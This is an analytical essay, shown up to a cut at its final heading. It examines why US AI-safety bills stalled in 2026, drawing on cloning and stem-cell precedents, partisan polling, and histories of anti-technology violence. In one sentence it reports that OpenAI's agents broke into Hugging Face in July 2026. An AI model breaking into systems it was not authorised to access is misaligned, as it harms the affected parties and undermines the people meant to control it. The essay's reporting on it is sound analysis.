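Opponents of a practice can fail to ban it, even when they are a majority, if they disagree about what else to ban with it. Suppose that 40 per cent of a parliament want to ban only X, 35 per cent will accept only a ban on X and Y together, and 25 per cent want neither banned. Although 75 per cent oppose X, a bill to ban X alone loses by 60 to 40, because the members who insist on a joint ban vote with those who want no ban. A bill to ban both loses by 65 to 35, so X remains legal.

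In the cloning talks, X was reproductive cloning and Y was research cloning. The percentages are invented, and a treaty also differs from a law because a country can refuse to join it. A ban on X alone would pass if more than ten of the 35 percentage points who want both banned, or about 29 per cent of that group, settled for it. They might refuse on principle, because a narrow ban seems to approve of Y. They might also refuse for tactical reasons, because once X is illegal, the people who cared only about X no longer need their support, and a promise to discuss Y later may be worth little.

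A higher threshold makes compromise harder. If the bill against X needed 60 per cent support, 57 per cent of the group would have to give way, or 20 of its 35 percentage points. If it needed two-thirds, about 76 per cent of the group would have to.

The US Congress had similar trouble with cloning. In 2001, and again in 2003, the House passed a bill to ban both reproductive cloning and cloning for research. Some senators wanted to ban reproductive cloning but protect research, while others would accept only the House's version, and the Senate passed neither.

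### The AI bills of 2026

By early December 2026 neither house of Congress had voted on a bill setting safety rules for the most advanced AI models. It was not for lack of proposals:

| Bill | Main requirement | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, risk plans and incident reports from developers of the largest models | Limits on state AI laws, and a federal power to suspend dangerous work |
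| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Federal power to order a shutdown |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | No federal control of the switch |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Provisions on civil liberties and labour |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence | A pause in advanced AI development until a new agency exists |

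Audits and incident reports may be the easiest measures to agree on. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports his remarks and describes how the main bipartisan package stalled. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in June, then divided it into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

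The draft coupled the safety rules with preemption, under which federal law would override state law. For three years, states could not have enforced their own laws on how companies develop AI models. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, so preemption is the main attraction of a federal law for many of them, but it gives many state politicians a reason to oppose one. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

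In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban had no safety rules attached and was a stronger form of preemption than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Their bill would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

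On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, under which states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. This should please the state lawmakers, but it gives companies much less reason to support the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. As in the cloning talks, removing the part that one group objects to may lose the votes of another. But these groups have more room to bargain than a country that considers research cloning to be killing, because they could compromise on preemption. A shorter freeze or a narrower list of protected state laws might satisfy both.

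Disagreement over shutdown powers is similar but milder. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to turn a system off. A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave that decision to the company. His bill may seem useless to people who distrust the companies but preferable to those who distrust the government.

Bundling cannot fully explain the stall, because Kennedy's short bill also failed. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and offered a committee to study superintelligence instead.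 Kennedy thought another study would only cause more delay. Paul's objection doesn't show how many senators would have opposed the bill in a normal vote.

A normal vote required the party leaders to make time for it. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not rush AI legislation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats asked him to postpone the coming six-week recess until the House had passed safeguards, but he had signalled that the House would not act before it left. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

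Congress was also passing little on any subject. It had enacted 121 laws since January 2025, the second-lowest total of any Congress in four decades, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Tom Sanders of Newsweek in *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms* (2026). Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed unfinished business that included a budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" An AI bill may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so its failure is only weak evidence that members oppose its contents.

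Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) gives his view some support: after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But Joe Biden, who was then president, wanted to sign them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress introduced new bills within days of learning who was responsible, but none had become law by December. A worse incident might change that, though it would still have to change the current president's mind or persuade many Republicans to vote against him.

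### What changes in January

The new Democratic majorities will remove one obstacle. From January, Democrats will decide which bills come up for a vote, run the committees and be able to subpoena executives. House committee chairs can use hearings to find out about accidents that companies would rather not discuss, without needing the president's permission. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects this oversight to come first, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

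Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If none of them defect, they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, which looks attainable for a modest bill on audits. Overriding a veto with every member voting takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even a united Democratic party would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House, which would require a revolt in the president's party.

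Democrats agree that AI needs guardrails, but their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter like a bank's, and some want to ban superintelligence. They also disagree about who should write the law. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

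Trump has called the danger that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Reagan's resistance to the nuclear freeze suggests that Trump could oppose a popular limit on a dangerous technology for years. In September, 64 per cent of Americans told an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, but that does not show whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed. Reagan also faced re-election in 1984, and McFarlane recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to his chances. Trump cannot run again, so voters will have to put pressure on him through Republicans who can.

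Trump has left himself room to bargain. On 20 November he promised to veto whatever Democrats sent him, but said his vetoes might lead them to work with him and "get a lot of great things done", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026). He singled out health care as an area for a deal. On AI, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework, which asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. A law confined to those subjects could pass without addressing superintelligence.

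Congress also has less financial leverage over AI than it had over nuclear weapons. It could buy fewer MX missiles because the government was paying for them, but private investors pay for most AI development. Members can still attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, as they did to end nuclear testing. Johnson and Jeffries both support using this year's defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China. Such limits would be binding, but they would restrict Chinese developers and leave American companies free to continue.

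State laws may put more pressure on Congress than the polls do. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety of the most advanced models. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single federal one. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because of the states. If she is right, a federal law that overrode state laws too early would reduce the pressure for stronger federal rules.

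In the first week of December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, with a budget of at least a million dollars, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. It took the nuclear freeze as its model. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to impose the pause. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and their independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Any AI bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

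## How opinion splits along party and religious lines

Several of the stalled AI bills had sponsors from both parties. Bipartisan sponsorship would be harder to maintain if Republican and Democratic voters came to hold opposing views on AI, as they largely did on embryonic stem cells.

Two parties split on a survey question when most supporters of one take the opposite side from most supporters of the other. The partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between the two groups. If every Democrat and 51 per cent of Republicans want to limit a technology, the gap is 49 points, but a politician who backs the limit agrees with most voters in both parties. If 51 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans want it, the parties have split, but the gap is only 2 points. Few politicians would worry about a split that narrow, so it helps to know each party's percentage.

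Two groups can also share an opinion but differ in how strongly they hold it. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought it unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, but 48 per cent of Democrats thought it very unlikely, compared with 31 per cent of Republicans. People can also hold an alarming belief without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues.

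The public can split even when experts agree. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, yet American parties are divided over it. Most experts think the genetically modified foods on sale are safe. Many Americans doubt this, but the doubters come from both parties.

### Embryos and federal money

The stem-cell dispute was mainly about morality. Opponents held that an embryo has the moral status of a person from conception, so destroying one for its cells is killing, however many patients might benefit. Some supporters replied that an embryo a few days old, which has no nerves or organs, lacks that status. Others pointed out that fertility clinics had frozen far more embryos than their patients would ever use and would discard many of them. This last argument appealed to some opponents of abortion, including Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah.

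In January 1996, before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells, Congress attached a rule to a spending bill that barred the health department from paying for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Congress has renewed the rule, known as the Dickey–Wicker amendment, every year since. It did not cover private money, which paid for the Wisconsin work that isolated the cells in 1998. Lawyers in the Clinton administration then concluded that the government could fund research on the cells as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryos. Officials wrote guidelines on this basis but had awarded no grants when George W. Bush became president in 2001.

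In a televised address on 9 August 2001, Bush announced a compromise. The government would fund research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. He reasoned that the embryos used to create those lines were already dead, and that federal money would give nobody a reason to destroy more. He said that more than 60 lines existed, but researchers could eventually obtain only about 20.

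The compromise governed federal funding for more than seven years but did not settle the argument. In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to fund research on newer lines from surplus clinic embryos. Democrats supported the bill 187 to 14, and Republicans opposed it 180 to 50. The Senate passed it 63 to 37 in July 2006, with 19 Republicans in favour. Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell about 50 votes short of overriding him. He vetoed a similar bill in 2007.

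Supporters had meanwhile turned to the states for funding instead of the federal government. In November 2004, 59 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor, had endorsed it. Connecticut and Illinois followed with smaller sums.

President Barack Obama ended Bush's restriction in March 2009. The Dickey–Wicker amendment stayed in force, so laboratories could use federal money to study new stem-cell lines but still needed non-federal money to create them.

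By then biologists had found a method that avoided much of the conflict. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells much like embryonic ones. In November 2007 his group and one in Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. Opponents of embryo research could support this work without compromising their principles, and scientists could now make cells that matched a particular patient. Some scientists still wanted embryonic cells, partly to compare with the reprogrammed ones, but the dispute lost most of its urgency.

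This solution was possible because opponents objected to how scientists obtained the cells and had nothing against curing diseases. Someone who fears that people will lose control of a superintelligent machine objects to the machine itself, so building it differently would help only if that also made it controllable. Specialised systems that designed drugs but could not act on their own might satisfy some of these people, but not a company or government that wanted superintelligence for its power.

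The split over stem-cell research was sharpest among politicians. In Gallup's yearly survey, the share of Americans who called the research morally acceptable rose from 52 per cent in 2002 to 64 per cent in 2007, while Bush was defending his policy. White evangelical Protestants remained the most opposed of the large religious groups. Most Catholics supported the research, although their bishops condemned it.

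Other rich countries argued about embryo research too, but Gross (2006), in *Scientific Illiteracy and the Partisan Takeover of Biology*, observed that Americans' reservations about science were unusually centred on religion. Gross also observed that religious groups were turning stem cells and evolution into political issues. In Britain, where the law allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, the subject never became a contest between the main parties.

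### How a question acquires sides

Few people study embryology or machine learning before they form an opinion. Many take a cue from a politician they trust, a reasonable shortcut if the politician shares their aims. Cues should work best when a party's leaders agree, but Republican leaders disagreed about stem-cell research. Nancy Reagan, the widow of a Republican president, campaigned for it, and Bill Frist, the party's leader in the Senate, broke with Bush over it in 2005. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had voted in the Senate for the bill that Bush vetoed. This disagreement may have made it easier for more than a fifth of House Republicans to defy the president, though it could equally have reflected doubts that their voters already had.

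People also judge new technologies by values from older disputes. Even those who knew nothing about stem cells could see a similarity between research on embryos and abortion, on which the parties had already taken sides. Genetically modified food had no such counterpart in American politics. A left-wing environmentalist might dislike the companies that sold it, and a religious conservative might dislike tampering with creation, but neither party made it a party issue.

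Once people have taken a side, motivated reasoning helps keep them there. They look for, interpret and remember information in ways that protect what they already believe. For example, an opponent of embryo research might remember every success with adult cells while a supporter remembers every patient whom embryonic cells could one day help, and both might have their facts right.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested whether education reduces the division, as it should if ignorance were the cause. They combined the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, which had representative samples of 4,510 and 2,044 Americans. Respondents had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and had described their religion as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.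 The researchers compared these answers with views on stem cells, genetically modified food, nanotechnology, climate change, human evolution and the Big Bang. They measured education by highest qualification, whether someone had taken science at both school and college, and score on a test of scientific knowledge.

Political ideology and religion were separately associated with support for government funding of stem-cell research. Support, measured on a four-point scale, fell by 0.16 points with each step towards the conservative end of the seven-point political scale. People at opposite political ends therefore differed by almost one point (6 × 0.16 = 0.96) when their religion, education and other characteristics were the same. The difference between the liberal and fundamentalist ends of the religious scale was about 0.4 points.

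The gap between the political extremes on stem cells was about 0.7 points wider among people who had studied science at school and college than among everyone else. Drummond and Fischhoff found similar widening with education on evolution, the Big Bang and climate change, though not with every measure of education. They found none on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Better-educated conservatives and liberals evidently disagree only about the contested technologies on which their groups have taken sides.

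The effects were small. On stem cells, none of the links between education and political division accounted for more than about 2 per cent of the variation that the rest of the model left unexplained. Only 141 people answered all the necessary questions on climate change, so that result is much less certain than the one on stem cells, which is based on 985 people. Respondents were asked whether the government should pay for stem-cell research, and a conservative who liked the research but disliked public spending might have answered no. The surveys are also old and cover only one country.

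It is unclear why education should have this effect. Educated people may be better at motivated reasoning, or education may raise their confidence faster than their knowledge, which would make their opinions more extreme. Drummond and Fischhoff also speculate that educated people are more likely to know which side their party or church has chosen. This would explain the result on genetically modified food, because there was no party line on it in America. But the survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that education caused the divisions.

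An earlier review, *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, is somewhat at odds with their finding on nanotechnology, which it lists with stem cells and climate change among the subjects on which knowledgeable people from different social groups disagree most. Still, the studies give campaigners on AI little reason to expect that better public information will prevent a split, since the best-informed voters may be the first to divide if views on AI become a sign of party loyalty.

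### Where the parties stood in late 2026

We can tell gaps from splits on AI by comparing each party's answers to the same question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October. Politico polled 2,064 adults in mid-September and grouped them by their 2024 vote, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July.

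| View | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) | Split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76 | 54 | 22 | No |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 80 | 58 | 22 | No |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 80 | 54 | 26 | No |
| AI development should pause | Politico | 58 | 44 | 14 | No |
| I oppose a new data centre in my community | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 81 | 58 | 23 | No |
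| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40 | 24 | 16 | No |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 63 | 47 | 16 | Narrowly |
| There is a high risk that AI will increase inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66 | 36 | 30 | Yes |

The parties split on whether AI is bad for society because a narrow majority of Republicans, 51 per cent, called it good. If about 30 per cent of the people polled were Republicans, the margin of error on their 4-point preference for "good" is at least 7 points either way, so Republicans as a whole may be evenly divided. Other questions make the split more credible. In the same poll, 57 per cent of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55 per cent of Democrats said it was bad for them. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found in April that 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61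 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

Americans were thus more divided over whether they liked AI than over whether the government should restrain it. People can like AI and still want limits on it, just as people who like cars can want speed limits. The question of restraint matters more to a politician drafting a law, and most Republicans agreed with most Democrats on it.

A pause had less support on the right, where 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted one and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Support seems to depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety was proven, compared with 48 per cent of all adults in Politico's poll. The institute campaigns for such limits, and its question included a reason for the pause and a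 condition for ending it.

The parties differed on the extinction question, but most people in both did not call the risk high. In Politico's poll, which offered more grades of risk, 72 per cent of voters on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 per cent on each side thought it almost certain. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans concerned that some technology would end the human race. Answers to such questions are hard to interpret because, as a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out about similar wording, "concerned" can describe how likely someone thinks extinction is or how much the possibility troubles them.

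CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. Views did not closely follow party or age. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so expectations about work may predict opinions of AI better than party does.

The two parties' voters also share some priorities. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very important goal for the government, and the shares were similar in each party. Democrats and Republicans differed on values that the parties were already arguing about. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with China. Boston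 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that in another AP-NORC poll that year, about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The Democratic share had been about half in 2025.

How politicians describe a limit on AI could therefore decide whether it divides voters. Most voters in both parties would initially support a bill to keep people in control of powerful machines. It might lose many Republicans if its sponsors presented it as climate policy, and many Democrats could lose interest if its stated main purpose were to beat China.

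### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, against 31 per cent of Democrats. In 2023, the figures were 59 per cent for Republicans and 46 per cent for Democrats. By June 2026, Democrats were the more concerned, at 56 per cent against 49 per cent of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Opinion among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

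Views of the danger to humanity seem to have shifted in the same direction. In May 2023, 70 per cent of Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Joe Biden's thought AI threatened humanity, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. Two months later, Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually endanger humanity. In the autumn 2026 polls, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but these polls asked different questions, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable.

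Trump's posts in September 2026 cannot have started this reversal, because Pew had finished its survey by then. The parties may have been level in October 2025, when Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans considered AI a serious risk to society. The gap between age groups was wider, with 57.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 taking that view, compared with 44.1 per cent of those over 64.

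A simpler explanation is that voters judge AI partly by who is in power. Trump has promoted the industry since early 2025, which gives Democrats who distrust him a reason to distrust AI. The views of people at the ideological extremes changed most, which fits this explanation because they tend to follow politics closely. But liberal Democrats also care more about inequality and the environment, and AI's effects on both became more prominent in the same years. If a Democratic president promoted AI and the parties swapped positions again, that would suggest the president's stance matters more than these values.

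The cue became much stronger on 14 September 2026, when Trump wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world (RTL Today, *I am the hoax buster*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. A week later he repeated the comparison with climate change. Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) endorsed his message and remarked that public opinion had not yet caught up. Other conservative media were less willing to follow him. Three days after the first posts, The Blaze stressed how closely left and right agreed about the danger.

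Republican voters did not obviously follow Trump either. Before the posts, 58 per cent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A month after the posts, 54 per cent told ABC/Post/Ipsos much the same. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and the earlier survey included about 500 Republicans, few enough that a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The polls would probably have picked up a large effect from the posts, but a slow one might not have appeared yet.

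Republicans are divided over Trump's record on AI. In the October poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with the MAGA movement approved of how he was handling it, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. People also trust the parties less on AI than on most subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better.

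The agreement between the parties could still break down quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, 54 per cent of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, and a 5-point fall would leave the parties split, with less than half of Republicans holding that view. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans concerned about AI fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2026, though by only 1 point in the final year.

### Religion, and other countries

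AI has not divided Americans by religion as stem cells did. Fox News found in April that Catholic voters were only mildly more favourable towards AI than voters overall, at 52 per cent compared with 43 per cent. Evangelical leaders signed the 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence, but most white evangelicals vote for the party whose president opposes such limits. Evangelical voters usually heard the same message about stem cells from their pastors and from Bush, whereas some now hear opposite messages about superintelligence from their pastors and the president, so religion and party are less likely to reinforce each other.

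The figures from outside the United States are older and do not show how parties differ. Axios cites a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG in which 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought AI needed regulation. Confidence in the government to regulate it varied much more between countries, from 86 per cent in China and 70 per cent in India to 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. The Chinese figure may be too high, because people in an authoritarian state can be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government. A European or Asian country could easily agree on regulation while American parties fought over it, just as Britain reached agreement on embryo research.

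### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 a researcher considered whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. Unlike honest scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, politicised scepticism is public doubt that serves some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. The precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s argued that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer and that governments should therefore wait. At the time, the researcher saw only hints of this in the debate over superintelligence. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and seldom attacked their opponents personally.

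The researcher expected companies to become more interested in such a campaign if advanced AI became profitable, and thought it might work even better than tobacco's. Many of the people who understand the technology best are employed to build it. Scepticism was already common among academic computer scientists, so a company would not need to pay for it. Nobody can settle the question by experiment until a superintelligence exists, and by then it might be too late. Some of the companies also own the platforms where the public would debate it. The researcher also considered whether companies might do the opposite and express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation.

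Events have followed the prediction only in part. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and several called for a slowdown in 2026, whereas tobacco executives did nothing comparable. Some of the industry's money did go towards opposing regulation, including donations from Marc Andreessen and, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But a donor can oppose a regulation without denying the danger, so this spending is not by itself politicised scepticism.

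The doubt came most loudly from the White House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, Basu reports. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took this as a sign that something was wrong, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. A warning is normally more believable when it could cost the person giving it money. The more serious reason for suspicion is that the rules might hurt smaller rivals more, which would make the warning less believable. Townhall argues similarly that a large regulatory system would let the biggest companies capture their regulators.

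It is difficult to tell which of these doubts are politicised, because the definition depends on motive. The New Republic notes that Trump has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies that are investing in AI, and he sees the AI boom as part of his legacy. He may still sincerely think the danger is imaginary. Motives are also hard to judge on the other side, since a company that warns about AI may gain from the rules it asks for. In either case the argument has to be judged on its merits, and listeners mostly take an attack on someone's motives as a cue to which side they belong to.

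One of the researcher's suggestions was that experts try to reach a consensus and make it known. The climate debate gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed its early users, notes that much of the American public became more sceptical of man-made climate change as the experts came to agree. The post attributes this to motivated reasoning and the social rewards for sharing one's neighbours' beliefs, and warns people worried about AI not to overstate their certainty or treat their audience as stupid. Its ideas about persuasion are admittedly tentative, but the advice is easy to follow, and campaigners who want Republican votes for a limit on superintelligence have little to gain from making support for it a test of opposition to Trump.

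## How a protest movement comes to include violence

Most people who want limits on AI vote, lobby or march for them. But in April 2026 someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and four days later a man allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI. Radicalisation is the process by which people come to accept or use violence for a cause. Violence here means injuring people or knowingly putting them in danger.

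Extreme opinions alone do not make a person violent. A pacifist may want every advanced AI laboratory closed tomorrow, and someone who only dislikes one building may use a gun. Civil disobedience differs from both because people who practise it break a law openly and accept the legal consequences. Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* describes the members' plan to stand trial and plead necessity, the defence that they had committed a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

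Damage to property is harder to classify. Trampling a field of maize endangers nobody, but a fire in an office can kill a cleaner or a firefighter even if the arsonist meant only to destroy files. Arson therefore counts as violence here and crop destruction normally does not, although a scientist who loses a year's work when a crop is destroyed may see little difference between the two.

### Sabotage against biotechnology

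European opponents of GM crops destroyed field trials while they were winning the political argument. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others damaged a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They acted openly and expected to be arrested. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage the following year, after they argued that they had been protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen. In France the farmers' leader José Bové went to prison in 2003 for his part in similar actions.

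In the United States a secret network called the Earth Liberation Front turned to arson. On New Year's Eve 1999 its members set fire to offices at Michigan State University that housed a programme on biotechnology for poor countries, causing about $1 million of damage. A judge later sentenced one of them to almost 22 years in prison. In May 2001 other members burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington, which cost about $7 million to rebuild. Nobody was hurt in either fire. The Washington arsonists believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees, but he was mostly using conventional cross-breeding.

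Their mistake fits a finding about strong opponents of GM food in general. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, asked a representative sample of about 500 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they tended to score and the better they thought they understood it. The results were similar in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

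An "extreme opponent" in these surveys was someone at the far end of a scale of opinion, not someone willing to burn a laboratory. The climate result also shows that people with extreme views are not always overconfident. Assuming that people who fear superintelligence are overconfident would be rash, since some of the founders of modern AI research have given such warnings themselves. The pattern might still hold among the general public, but nobody can infer that from a study of GM food.

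### Why the campaigns against nuclear weapons were mostly peaceful

Campaigners against nuclear weapons believed far more was at stake than opponents of GM crops did. Jonathan Schell's widely read book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that a nuclear war could end the human species. Yet the nuclear freeze campaign of those years worked through marches, ballots and Congress. Two days after the large New York march of June 1982, police arrested more than 1,600 people who had sat down outside the UN missions of the nuclear powers. A few activists damaged property, but hardly anyone in the movement attacked people. In 1980, eight Catholic pacifists hammered on missile parts in a Pennsylvania factory, then waited for the police.

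The way the groups were organised probably explains part of the difference between the peace groups and the Earth Liberation Front. The peace groups trained participants in nonviolence, and their churches and public leaders had reputations to lose. The Front had no membership list. Anyone could commit a crime in its name, and nobody had the authority to stop them. The European crop campaigners were closer to the peace groups, because they expected to explain themselves to a jury and so had good reason not to hurt anyone.

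Access to politics does not fully explain why some protesters turn to violence. The freeze campaigners could win votes, which gave them a reason to stay within the law, but Europeans were still destroying genetically modified crops after supermarkets had given in and governments had stopped approving them. The choice of target may also have mattered. Field trials were easy to reach, and destroying one ended the experiment, whereas soldiers guarded the missiles, and damaging one would have left thousands more.

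Some of the worst violence against technology came from outside any protest movement. Theodore Kaczynski, an American who wanted to bring down industrial society, worked alone. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23, including a geneticist and a computer scientist. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA killed two senior engineers of the Lemóniz nuclear power station in 1981 and 1982, and the station never opened. ETA was already an armed organisation when it took up the cause, which many peaceful Basques shared. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) similarly distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology from those who use anger about technology for another purpose. Regulating AI well might ease some of the anger that both kinds draw on, but it would not give either of them what they want.

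### The attacks and threats over AI

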